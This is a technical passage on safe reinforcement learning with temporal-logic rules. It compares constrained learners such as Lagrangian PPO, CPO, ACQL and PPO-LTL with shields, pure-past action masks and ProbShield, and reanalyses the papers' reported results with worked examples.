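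Alur and colleagues also report a concurrent result by Yang, Littman and Carbin that rules out PAC guarantees for every "non-finitary" LTL objective, meaning one for which no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the agent has succeeded.

A fixed episode length removes the difficulty because every episode has a definite verdict, but the score applies only to episodes of that length. If an agent is 99% safe over 250 steps and its risk stays constant, it is about 90% safe over 2,500. A lower bound on the transition probabilities also helps. If an evaluator knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, and an action is tried 300 times without a particular bad outcome, that outcome is unlikely to be possible.

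Goodall and Belardinelli assume a finite horizon $H^*$ such that if an action's risk of ever leading to a violation reaches the permitted level, its risk of doing so within the next $H^*$ steps does too. In their examples, a car too close to an obstacle to stop will hit it within a limited time, and a submarine that fails to surface will run out of oxygen. In practice, they treat $H^*$ as a setting that a designer can increase until the agent is safe enough, and they suggest starting with the longest distance from the automaton's initial state to its violation state.

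How reasonable a limited lookahead is depends on the environment. In Media Streaming, the check covers only the next five steps. A buffer with six packets cannot run empty in that time, so the check misses any later risk. But if the agent always chooses "fast", the buffer level falls with a probability of 7% and rises with a probability of 27% in each step, so the chance of ever losing all six packets is about $(0.07/0.27)^6$, or 0.03%. That is small enough to ignore, since an even split of the permitted 4% over 40 steps allows 0.1% per step. In the two-room example with $\delta$ at one in a million, the agent would have to look about 51,000 steps ahead to see a risk of 5%, and it could calculate that number only if it already knew $\delta$.

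### Which limits can an evaluator impose?

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues distinguish four classes of constraint. In the table, "violated" labels the automaton's violation state, with a number added when there are several rules.

| Class | Example | What an evaluator has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\big] \le 0.05$ | The average cost of an episode |
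| Avoidance probability | $P(F\, \mathit{violated}) \le 0.05$ | The share of episodes with a violation |
| Several avoidance limits | $P(F\, \mathit{violated}_1) \le 0.01$ and $P(F\, \mathit{violated}_2) \le 0.05$ | One such share for each rule |
| Continuing probabilistic logic (CPCTL) | $P_{\ge 0.95}\big(G\, P_{\ge 0.9}(G\,\neg \mathit{violated})\big)$ | Probabilities from the states that the agent passes through |

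Separate limits prevent an agent from trading one kind of harm for another. Suppose a robot must avoid collisions in at least 99% of episodes and meet its deadlines in at least 95%. Together, these limits guarantee that it does both in at least 94% of episodes. A single limit requiring it to do both in at least 94% would allow it to collide in 6%.

CPCTL also allows one probability inside another. The example in the table requires that, in at least 95% of episodes, the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe is below 90%. Suppose an agent takes a gamble with a 50% chance of staying safe in 8% of its episodes and is otherwise safe. It becomes unsafe in 4% of episodes, so it meets an ordinary avoidance limit of 5%. It fails the nested formula, which counts all 8%, including the episodes in which the gamble succeeded.

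A trace doesn't show such near misses. To find them by simulation, an evaluator would have to restart the environment many times from each state of every episode. Simulating 300 continuations from every state of 1,000 hundred-step episodes would take 30 million runs. On a small grid, a program can calculate the inner probabilities exactly instead.

The logic can also express some rules about order without an automaton. Its only temporal operator is a "continuing" weak until, $\Phi_1\, W_c\, \Phi_2$, in which $\Phi_1$ must still hold when $\Phi_2$ first becomes true. For example, $P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg A\; W_c\; B)$ requires the agent to stay out of A before it reaches B in at least 99% of episodes. This differs from the precedence rule only if a cell is both A and B, because the formula forbids the agent to enter such a cell before it has reached B elsewhere. "Always $\Phi$" is the special case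 in which $\Phi_2$ is "false". The logic cannot count steps, so a rule such as the ten-step medic deadline still needs the product MDP.

Researchers can use more than one class of constraint. MASA-Safe-RL's *Constraints* describes a tutorial that applies the library's single-agent constraints to the same environment and the same scripted actions, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the constraint.

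## How are constrained learning methods adapted to such rules?

On the product MDP, the cost of breaking a history-dependent rule no longer depends on the past, so researchers can apply existing constrained learning methods almost unchanged. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Run the rule automaton beside the environment and feed it the labels of every state the agent reaches, including the first.
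2. Append the automaton's state to the agent's observation, usually as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current state.
3. Charge a cost of 1 when the automaton enters its violation state, and nothing otherwise.
4. Pass the reward, the cost and a cost limit to a constrained learner.

Without step 2, a learner in the three-cell example could learn only the average cost of the move from J to A, because it could not tell whether the agent had already been to B.

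### Lagrangian methods and CPO

A Lagrangian method puts a price on cost. If $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the cost limit, the method looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The learner improves the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$, measures the average cost $\hat J_C$ in the latest episodes, and then updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

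$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

The penalty for breaking a rule rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule its own multiplier, so the penalty for breaking one rule can rise without affecting the others.

The three cells show how this works. Let $x$ be the share of episodes in which the agent goes straight to A and breaks the rule. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is worth 1 on the direct route and $0.99^2 = 0.9801$ on the route through B. With a limit of 5%, the objective is

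$$x + 0.9801\,(1 - x) - \lambda\,(x - 0.05).$$

An agent that breaks the rule gains 0.0199 in reward but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. The best policy always breaks the rule if $\lambda$ is below 0.0199 and never breaks it if $\lambda$ is above 0.0199.

Suppose that $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.01, and the learner finds the best policy before every update. The first three policies always break the rule, and each raises $\lambda$ by 0.0095, so it reaches 0.0285. The next policies never break the rule, and each lowers $\lambda$ by 0.0005. After 18 of them, $\lambda$ is 0.0195 and the agent goes straight to A again. From then on, each policy that always breaks the rule is followed by 19 that never do. The average over training is 5%, as required, but no single policy has a violation probability near 5%. Real learners change their policies gradually, which makes these swings smaller,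 but an evaluator still has to test the final policy.

Some methods keep the multiplier fixed. Goodall and Belardinelli include a version of Q-learning with a constant penalty, which they set to 100 for Media Streaming and 10 for the other tabular environments. A constant penalty does not depend on the limit. In the three cells, no constant penalty would reliably produce a violation probability of 5%.

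Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update to policies close to the current one, meaning that their action probabilities differ little on average. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost. CPO carries no multiplier over from one update to the next, so it can respond to a violation at once, whereas a Lagrangian method responds only after its multiplier has risen.

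Both methods estimate cost from recent episodes. If an agent breaks its rule in 1% of episodes, a batch of 50 episodes contains no violation 61% of the time. The estimated cost is then zero, so the learner gets no signal that the agent breaks the rule.

### Making a sparse cost denser

Under the medic rule in Colour Bomb V2, the agent incurs a cost ten steps after it touches a bomb. Q-learning estimates the future reward or cost of each action in each state, and updates each estimate using the estimate for the next state. In basic Q-learning, a cost therefore moves back one product state at a time. The agent has to pass through the countdown at least eleven times before the estimate for stepping onto the bomb reflects the cost.

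An early remedy was to learn a denser cost that gives the agent feedback before a violation is complete. In *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) translated constraints into finite automata and added the automaton's state to the agent's observation, as described above. They also used the automaton states to learn this cost function.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds feedback without changing which policies are best. A designer assigns a number $v(q)$, the potential, to each automaton state, and the agent receives the cost

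$$c' = c + \gamma\, v(q') - v(q)$$

when the automaton moves from $q$ to $q'$. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of the added terms is $-v(q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the automaton's first state. This total is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

Goodall and Belardinelli compare two ways to choose the potentials. In the first, taken from work on reward machines, a program computes them from the automaton alone and gives higher values to states closer to a violation. For illustration, let the potential be $0.9^k$, where $k$ is the smallest number of steps to the violation state, and ignore discounting. Under the medic rule, "nothing due" is eleven steps from a violation and has a potential of 0.314. Touching a bomb raises the potential to 0.349, which adds a cost of 0.035. Five more steps without treatment raise it to 0.590, which adds a further 0.242.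 If the agent then completes its recovery, it receives a cost of −0.277, which cancels both earlier costs.

The other choice adapts cycle experience replay (CyclER), which Shah and colleagues developed for tasks the agent must repeat forever. CyclER rewards partial progress around a cycle of automaton states, so the agent doesn't have to complete the cycle before it learns anything. Goodall and Belardinelli's version for safety rules sets $v(q)$ to the length of the shortest path from $q$ back to the automaton's initial state. Under the medic rule, an agent that needs two more steps of treatment has a potential of 2, and one that has completed the first step has a potential of 1. The agent therefore gets part of its cost back as soon as it reaches a medic cell. The potential based on distance to a violation gives no credit for the first medic step, because an agent that leaves after that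 step is as close to a violation as one that never arrived.

The violation state has infinite potential in the cycle-based version because no path leads back from it. A program presumably has to use a large finite number instead, and the result depends on that number if training episodes stop early.

Counterfactual experience, which replays each observed move for every automaton state, spreads the cost signal faster. With the 22-state medic automaton, the agent learns from a single step onto a medic cell what that step would have done at every point of the countdown, even if nothing was due at the time.

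This works only if the automaton's state does not affect the environment's transitions, which is true in the product MDP. The learner must also be able to learn from actions its current policy did not choose. Q-learning can do this, but standard CPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, learn from episodes generated by the current policy.

### What shaping did on Colour Bomb V2

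Goodall and Belardinelli tested these techniques with two learners on Colour Bomb V2. The first, the model-free version of RECREG, learns a task policy for reward and a separate backup policy for safety. The second, Q-learning with a fixed penalty, subtracts cost from reward and learns a single policy. Their description does not make clear which rule they used.

Without counterfactual experience, both converged slowly. RECREG's safety probability was also low, because its backup policy took longer to learn.

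Shaping based on distance to a violation made RECREG slightly unstable and led it to settle on a worse policy. It harmed the penalty method far more, and learning collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earns no reward. With cycle-based shaping, RECREG became more stable and reached the best policy, and the penalty method improved in both safety and reward.

The theorem about unchanged rankings does not rule out such a collapse, because it describes the best policy, not how a learner finds it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to the difficulty of tuning penalties, since a small change in the cost can upset its balance with the reward. RECREG is less exposed to this problem because shaping changes only the cost used to train its backup policy.

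The theorem also does not fully cover RECREG's backup policy. That policy uses eventual discounting, so costs before a violation have a discount factor of 1, but the printed shaping term uses $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the added terms do not cancel, and an agent that waits in an automaton state with potential $v$ receives a bonus of $(1-\gamma)\,v$ at every step.

### Logically constrained reinforcement learning

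Logically constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), which Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening introduced in 2018, is an older approach that has no separate cost. It translates an LTL formula into an automaton and rewards the agent when the automaton makes progress towards acceptance. Breaking a safety rule makes acceptance impossible, so the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. Manganaris and colleagues list LCRL among methods that end the episode when the automaton makes an unsafe move.

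Ending the episode when the agent violates a rule is a weaker deterrent when less reward remains. An agent that expects ten more rewards has a strong reason to avoid a violation, but that reason disappears once it has collected everything. A separate cost penalizes the violation regardless of how much reward is left.

### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), from Manganaris and colleagues, keeps the product MDP but replaces the summed cost with a safety margin. A program translates the whole specification into an automaton and finds the automaton states from which the agent can no longer succeed. For every other automaton state $q$, it derives a condition $S(q)$ that the agent must maintain to avoid entering those failure states. In the task where the robot must stay out of region $o_1$ until it reaches $g_1$, the condition is "stay out of $o_1$" before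 the robot reaches $g_1$, and there is no condition afterwards.

The margin $c$ is positive when the condition holds and negative when it does not, and its size shows by how much. For a forbidden region, the size could be the distance to the region's edge, so the agent gets feedback as it approaches the region, before it breaks the rule.

ACQL trains two neural networks. One, $Q^r$, estimates future reward. The other, $Q^c$, estimates the lowest margin that will occur from now on, and its training target is

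$$\gamma_c \min\{c,\; Q^c_{\text{next}}\} + (1 - \gamma_c)\, c,$$

where $Q^c_{\text{next}}$ is the estimate for the next state. The agent considers only actions with $Q^c$ above 0 and picks the one with the highest $Q^r$. If no action qualifies, it picks the one with the highest $Q^c$. There is no multiplier to tune, because an action that looks unsafe is excluded however much reward it promises.

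The discount factor $\gamma_c$ determines how early $Q^c$ turns negative. Suppose the margin stays at $+1$ until a violation, where it drops to $-1$. The estimate $k$ steps before the violation is then $1 - 2\gamma_c^k$. At the initial $\gamma_c$ of 0.80, this is negative only in the last three steps before the violation. Manganaris and colleagues raise $\gamma_c$ during training to at most 0.98, which extends the warning to 34 steps. Their convergence proof requires $\gamma_c$ to approach 1, but they found that the network learned accurately only if $\gamma_c$ stayed slightly below 1.

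A warning of 34 steps is long enough to steer around an obstacle, but a deadline rule is harder to handle. During the countdown, only the last automaton states lead directly to a violation, so $S(q)$ imposes no condition in the earlier ones. The margin therefore gives no early feedback, and $Q^c$ has to propagate the risk of violation back through the whole countdown, as an ordinary cost estimate would.

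The formal constraint also allows some violations, because it only requires the expected lowest margin to be positive. If the lowest margin is $+0.5$ in 90% of episodes and $-0.5$ in 10%, the expectation is $+0.4$, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though it breaks the rule in one episode out of ten. This problem does not arise in a deterministic environment where every episode from a given start is the same.

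ACQL learns the task itself by showing the agent its current subgoals and using hindsight experience replay. After an episode, it replaces a subgoal in the record with the place where the agent ended up and rewards the steps near that place, so a failed attempt to reach $g_1$ becomes a successful attempt to reach somewhere else.

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The environments had no physical obstacles, so only the specification made a region forbidden. For each robot and task, they trained five agents with different random seeds for 5 million steps each and ran every agent for 16 episodes of 1,000 steps.

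The table compares ACQL with two other methods. The Logical Options Framework (LOF) learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step. CRM-RS combines reward machines with counterfactual experience and reward shaping, and ends the episode after a violation. Each cell gives the success rates of ACQL, LOF and CRM-RS, in that order.

| Task | Safety rule | Point mass | Quadcopter | Ant |
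|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach $g_1$, then $g_2$ | None | 83.8 / 98.8 / 0.0% | 100.0 / 98.8 / 0.0% | 98.8 / 91.2 / 1.2% |
| Reach $g_1$ and $g_2$ in any order | None | 98.8 / 100.0 / 61.3% | 92.5 / 92.5 / 0.0% | 98.8 / 76.2 / 2.5% |
| Reach $g_1$, never enter $o_1$ | Invariant | 100.0 / 0.0 / 3.8% | 95.0 / 15.0 / 2.5% | 85.0 / 8.8 / 3.8% |
| Reach $g_1$, then $g_2$; stay out of $o_1$ until $g_1$ | Precedence | 60.0 / 0.0 / 2.5% | 97.5 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 87.5 / 0.0 / 0.0% |
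| Alternate between $g_1$ and $g_2$, never enter $o_1$ | Invariant | 62.5 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 82.5 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 77.5 / 0.0 / 0.0% |

Only the fourth task has a history-dependent rule. ACQL does far better on it than the other methods, but its 60% success rate with the point mass is an average over five agents. With that average, the reported standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points is possible only if three agents succeeded in every episode and two in none.

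The table does not report safety separately from task completion, although the text describes ACQL as "consistently safe". An episode counts as a success only if the agent obeys the rule and completes the task (for the alternating task, at least one full loop). The two failed agents may have entered $o_1$ too early or never reached their goals.

LOF did well on the tasks without safety rules but mostly failed once a forbidden region was added, so its large penalty seems to have been a poor way to teach avoidance. CRM-RS failed most tasks even without a safety rule, so its failures on tasks with one are weak evidence against ending episodes early.

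The comparison leaves out Lagrangian methods and CPO. Manganaris and colleagues explain that standard safe learning methods handle only rules that stay the same throughout a task, and would need significant modification. The four-step recipe provides that modification by running such a method on the product MDP, and the resulting method would have been the most informative baseline.

An experiment with a modified ACQL partly fills this gap. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest margin with a discounted sum of costs, using the best of four cost limits, the success rate on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. This suggests that the margin is much easier to learn, at least for regions in space. The 75.4% is lower than the 87.5% average for the corresponding tasks in the main results, but the drop is much larger than this discrepancy. Removing hindsight experience replay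 also reduced the success rate, from 91.5% to 12.9% over all tasks except the alternating one.

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three places in a cabinet without touching the wall or the table. This safety rule was an invariant. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17% at 95% confidence. They then ran it on a real arm.

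### PPO with costs from temporal rules

Zhang and colleagues' method, PPO-LTL, follows the four-step recipe more closely. A separate automaton monitors each rule and charges a cost when the agent breaks it, with a higher weight for more serious rules. PPO normally changes a policy according to each action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average. PPO-LTL subtracts the advantages for cost from the advantage for reward:

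$$\hat A_{\text{mix}} = \hat A_r - \sum_k \lambda_k\, \hat A_c^{(k)}.$$

Here $\hat A_c^{(k)}$ is the cost advantage for rule $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is that rule's multiplier, which follows the update given earlier.

The monitors also cover goals. If the agent must eventually reach a place, the monitor keeps adding cost until it does. This encourages the agent to finish, but the total cost then no longer measures how often the agent breaks safety rules. For example, the paper's response rule $G(intersection \to F\, green)$ has no deadline, so any cost for it is a penalty for waiting.

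Monitoring adds little training time. Training took 235 seconds instead of 226 in the smaller of the two test environments, and less than 1% longer in the other.

In the smaller environment, Zones, a point robot moves among coloured areas under rules such as "avoid blue until green". This is a precedence rule, so remembering whether the robot has reached green could matter. Zhang and colleagues trained each method for 200,000 steps with three random seeds. PPO-LTL-A and PPO-LTL-B have cost limits of 0.05 and 0.07 and use different step sizes for the multiplier. PPO-Mask and PPO-Shielding intervene in the agent's choice of actions.

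| Method on Zones | Reward | Rate of hitting walls | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1% | None |
| PPO-Mask | 10.14 ± 2.82 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | None |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 ± 0.55 | 12.0 ± 2.0% | None |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0% | 0.00 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5% | 0.0048 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1% | 0.0018 |

None of these columns measures how often the agents broke the temporal rules. Hitting a wall violates an invariant, and plain PPO hit walls least often. Zhang and colleagues report a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian, which lacks the automaton, but give no such figure for PPO-LTL. They therefore publish no number to support their claim that their agents strictly follow the temporal rules.

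The constraint appears to have had little influence by the end of training, because the multipliers were so small. With a multiplier of 0.0048, a violation with a cost of 1 counts for only about 0.005 points of reward. This fits the results, since both versions of PPO-LTL are close to plain PPO in reward and wall hits. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier was 0.00, which made its objective the same as PPO's by that point, yet it earned five points more. Some other difference between the two programs, or an effect from earlier in training, must explain this gap.

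The other environment is the driving simulator CARLA, where the agents trained for 100,000 steps, again with three seeds. They observed an image segmented by object type, the car's own state and the state of the automaton. The violations Zhang and colleagues list are collisions, leaving the track, crossing lane markings, wrong heading, weaving, speeding and jerky steering. Most of these appear to be invariants, and detecting weaving and jerky steering requires only a short memory.

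PPO-LTL-A and PPO-LTL-B had cost limits of 0.02 and 0.1 here. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are two other safe learning methods. The last row shows a version of Zhang and colleagues' method with a cost for collisions but no temporal rules.

| Method on CARLA | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 0.083 ± 0.111 |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.336 ± 0.063 | 0.027 ± 0.011 |
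| PPO-Mask | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 0.010 ± 0.012 |
| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Collisions only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

PPO-LTL-A's collision rate is 45% lower than plain PPO's. If the ± values are standard deviations, this difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so three seeds are too few to establish it. The same results also report collision counts, which are 154.3 for PPO-LTL-A and 8.0 for plain PPO. Zhang and colleagues cite the shielded agent's count of 164.3 as a sign of reckless driving.

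PPO-LTL-B's route completion is a clearer advantage over the established methods, but it seems sensitive to its settings. The share of the route completed fell to 0.020 when the cost limit was 0.05 instead of 0.1, and to 0.045 when the limit was 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tried twenty further configurations, and only three completed more than a tenth of the route. One had very loose temporal limits, and the other two penalised only collisions. The better of these two, which is in the table, had a higher average than PPO-LTL-B, although its three runs varied widely. These results do not show that the temporal rules helped the car to drive.

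Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for an idealised version of PPO-LTL, which they interpret as convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective. The cost-limit part of the bound includes a term proportional to the largest amount by which any policy could miss that limit. This term does not shrink with more training, so the bound does not show that the agent will learn to respect the limit.

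### Is discouraging violations enough?

Goodall and Belardinelli object that constrained methods enforce safety only in expectation and often lack rigorous guarantees. They say ACQL's optimal policy is safe once training has converged, but that ACQL gives no explicit guarantee during learning. They also describe ACQL as a method of shaping and penalties, which is not quite right because it excludes actions rather than penalizing them. Their objection still applies, since ACQL has to learn which actions to exclude.

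To prove convergence, Manganaris and colleagues assume that the learner updates its estimate for every action in every state infinitely often. These include the actions that break the rule, so the guarantee for the final policy depends on unlimited violations during training. In their experiments, the agent explored by choosing a random action 10% of the time without consulting $Q^c$.

The main argument for constrained learning methods is that they need no model of the environment. A shield can give guarantees from the first step only if its designer specifies in advance what each action might lead to. A designer can do this for a 15×15 grid, but can hardly do it for a four-legged robot with continuous joint angles. A constrained learner needs only the rule, the labels and an environment to train in. Zhang and colleagues add that blocking actions can restrict exploration and change the data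 the agent learns from.

Learners usually practise in a simulator, where a violation does no harm. The reply is therefore strongest when a good simulator exists. Such a simulator is itself a model, although the learner only has to run it, not analyse it. For the robot arm, the simulated cabinet had exactly the same geometry as the real one. If the two had differed, a policy that had learned to avoid the simulated wall could have hit the real wall.

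The objection is much harder to answer if an agent has to learn on the real machine, because the agent then learns by committing real violations. Knowing the rule in advance reduces these violations but does not eliminate them. With counterfactual experience, an agent can work out how a move would have counted under the rule at another point in the countdown, but not where an untried move would have led.

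## How do shields and action masks enforce such rules?

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. An agent with a reliable shield can learn to follow a rule without ever breaking it, but the shield has to predict where an action might lead. Shields differ in where these predictions come from and in how much risk they allow.

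### The safety game

The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues built in 2017 allow no risk. They combine the rule automaton with an abstraction, a second finite automaton that describes what can happen after each action, but not how likely it is. The abstraction can omit anything irrelevant to the rule. In the water tank experiment, for example, the agent has to learn to save energy, but the abstraction leaves out energy and records only that between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and that between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second.

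Running the two automata side by side gives a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment picks the next labels and the agent replies with an action. The agent loses if the rule automaton ever enters its violation state. A program finds the winning region, the set of positions from which the agent can avoid losing forever, by elimination:

1. Remove every position in which the agent has already broken the rule.
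2. Remove every position where the environment has a move to which all of the agent's replies lead to a removed position.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more positions drop out.

The shield permits an action only if it leads to a position in the winning region.

The bomb rule from the 9×9 grid, which allows at most two consecutive steps on bombs, shows why the repetition matters. One example is a narrow corridor that ends at a wall and has bombs on its last two cells. The robot cannot stand still, and a second rule forbids it from walking into walls.

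| Robot's cell | Consecutive steps on bombs | Possible moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cell before the bombs | 0 | Away, or onto the first bomb | Winning |
| First bomb | 1 | Back, or onto the last bomb | Winning, but only the move back is safe |
| Last bomb | 2 | Back onto the first bomb, or into the wall | Lost, although no rule is broken yet |
| First bomb again | 3 | Any | Violation |

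The program first removes the violation, then the position on the last bomb. The shield therefore stops the robot on the first bomb, two moves before the violation would occur.

The water tank requires a longer lookahead. The tank must never reach 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 93 litres and the inflow is at its maximum with no outflow, the tank holds 99 litres three seconds later. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Solving the game, which has 602 positions here, produces this limit automatically.

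A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. This kind of shield also works for a policy that has finished learning.

Either kind can supply the memory that an agent lacks. In the three-cell example, an agent that always tries to go left from J would enter A at once. A post-posed shield sends it right until it has visited B, and then lets it go left. The agent completes the task without remembering anything, so a shielded agent's score is weak evidence of the agent's own memory.

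### What the first shields achieved

On the 9×9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for the wall rule and the bomb rule in 2 seconds. On the 15×9 grid, the shield against collisions with walls and the moving opponent took 0.6 seconds to compute. Both abstractions described the grid exactly.

The agents used Q-learning. Some could submit a ranking of three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only agents without a shield ever had negative rewards. On the smaller grid, the shielded agent reached the maximum reward and learned faster than the unshielded ones, while an unshielded agent with large penalties for violations never reached the maximum. On the larger grid, only a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected actions found the best path.

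The agent learns faster because each time the shield rejects an action, the agent can update its estimates for both the rejected action and the one it carried out. If the agent ranks three actions, it can update its estimates for up to four in a single step.

These results mainly concern learning speed and reward, because the shield made violations impossible by construction. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent in Seaquest, using the submarine's depth, oxygen and diver count from the simulator. The shield prevented violations of two rules about surfacing and left the agent's performance unchanged.

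An agent may come to depend on its shield. If it receives the normal reward after the shield replaces an unsafe action, it credits the unsafe action with the result of the safe one and has no incentive to stop proposing it. Penalties for corrected actions discourage this but do not guarantee that the final policy never proposes unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an abstraction their method's main downside, but consider it unavoidable, because without some model nobody can know which actions are unsafe. They prove that a shield blocks an action only if, under the abstraction, the agent might then break the rule whatever it does later. A vague abstraction allows many such possibilities, which makes the shield over-cautious. A wrong abstraction is worse, because if the environment does something the abstraction rules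 out, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Permissions written as formulas about the past

A designer can avoid the game by specifying directly when each action is allowed. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) attaches one formula to each action, and the agent may take the action only while its formula is true. The formulas use a temporal logic that refers to the past instead of the future. Its basic operators are "since" and "yesterday" (written $Y$ here), which refers to the previous step. For the rule "do not enter A before B", the formula for stepping into A would be "B was true at some point in the past".

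A program can evaluate such a formula without storing the history, because it needs only the current labels and the truth values of the formula's parts at the previous step. The work per step is proportional to the formula's length and doesn't depend on how long the episode has lasted. By contrast, the time to compute a shield from a temporal logic formula can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

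The difference is smaller for an agent that keeps a table with one entry per state. The number of true-or-false features a mask adds is proportional to the length of its formulas, but $n$ features can have up to $2^n$ combinations. Take the rule "do not enter A within ten steps of a visit to B", written with ten nested "yesterdays". The mask records whether the agent was in B at each of the last ten steps, which gives up to 1,024 combinations. An automaton needs only about a dozen states, because only the latest visit matters.

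Varricchione and colleagues use the water tank as an example, with these formulas for opening and closing the valve:

$$\varphi_{open} = (level \le 93) \wedge (closed \to (Y\,closed \wedge YY\,closed))$$

$$\varphi_{close} = (level \ge 4) \wedge (open \to (Y\,open \wedge YY\,open))$$

The shield derives the same limit of 93 litres from the game. The mask takes little computation partly because the designer has already done the lookahead.

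This also makes mistakes possible that game solving rules out. If opening and closing are the only two actions, as in the original tank, the printed mask can leave the agent with no permissible action. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. The first formula now forbids keeping the valve open because the level is above 93, and the second forbids closing it because it has been open for only one step. The limit of 93 should apply only when the valve changes from closed to open. A valve that is already open can stay open for another second at up to 97 litres:

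$$\varphi_{open} = (open \wedge level \le 97) \vee (closed \wedge Y\,closed \wedge YY\,closed \wedge level \le 93)$$

The formula for closing must change to match. Varricchione and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent always has at least one permissible action, and their example shows that a designer has to check this.

Under that assumption, they prove that an agent can learn the best policy that obeys the mask. The agent has to observe its own state and the truth values of the mask's formulas, which serve the same role as the automaton's state in the product MDP. They also prove that masks can express the same constraints as shields. In their experiments, they report that masks guaranteed compliance and could reduce the amount of experience an agent needed.

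The mask can use different features than the agent does. A hospital robot could navigate by its position while the mask uses the disinfection station's log, so a safety engineer could change the mask without redesigning the robot's sensors. Restraining bolts, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, also keep their features separate from the agent's. However, a bolt gives the agent extra reward when a formula about the episode is satisfied instead of blocking actions, so the agent can still break the rule while it learns.

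### Risk budgets for slippery floors

Shields that allow no risk fail in environments where the agent can slip. On the 9×9 Colour Bomb map, any action can make the agent slip in any other direction. In the safety game, the environment chooses the slips, so it can push the agent onto a bomb from almost any cell through a series of slips. If the rule bans bombs entirely, hardly any position is winning, and the shield can permit almost no actions.

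A probabilistic shield instead uses the smallest achievable probability of a violation from each product state ($v$ in earlier sections). Jansen and colleagues proposed such shields in 2020. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall argue in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this earlier approach has no formal guarantee and may violate the constraint in practice. Small risks add up over an episode, so limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk.

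Their own method, ProbShield, gives the agent a budget $b$ for the total risk it may still run. The budget starts at the permitted violation probability. With each action $a$, the agent also chooses a new budget $b(s')$ for every product state $s'$ it might reach. The choice has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s') \le b \qquad \text{and} \qquad b(s') \ge v(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

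The first condition prevents the budget from growing on average. The second ensures that the budget covers at least the unavoidable risk, which is 1 in a violated state. Together they guarantee that the probability of a violation never exceeds the starting budget, because every violated state uses up a budget of 1 and the average budget never exceeds its starting value. This holds whatever the agent does within the shield, including during training.

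Suppose an agent with a budget of 5% walks past bombs, with a 2.5% chance of slipping onto one at each step. The slip needs a budget of 1, so it uses up 2.5 percentage points. The other outcomes share what remains:

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.025}{0.975} = 0.0256.$$

The agent can afford a second step of this kind, which leaves it less than 0.1%, but not a third.

ProbShield can also permit mixtures of actions. In the three-cell example with a 5% limit, going straight to A would need a budget of 1, so the agent may not choose it with certainty. It may go left with 5% probability and right with 95% if it sets its later budget on the right to zero. This is the best policy on the product for that limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy within the shield comes close to the best safe policy, and that the gap shrinks as the estimate of $v$ becomes more precise.

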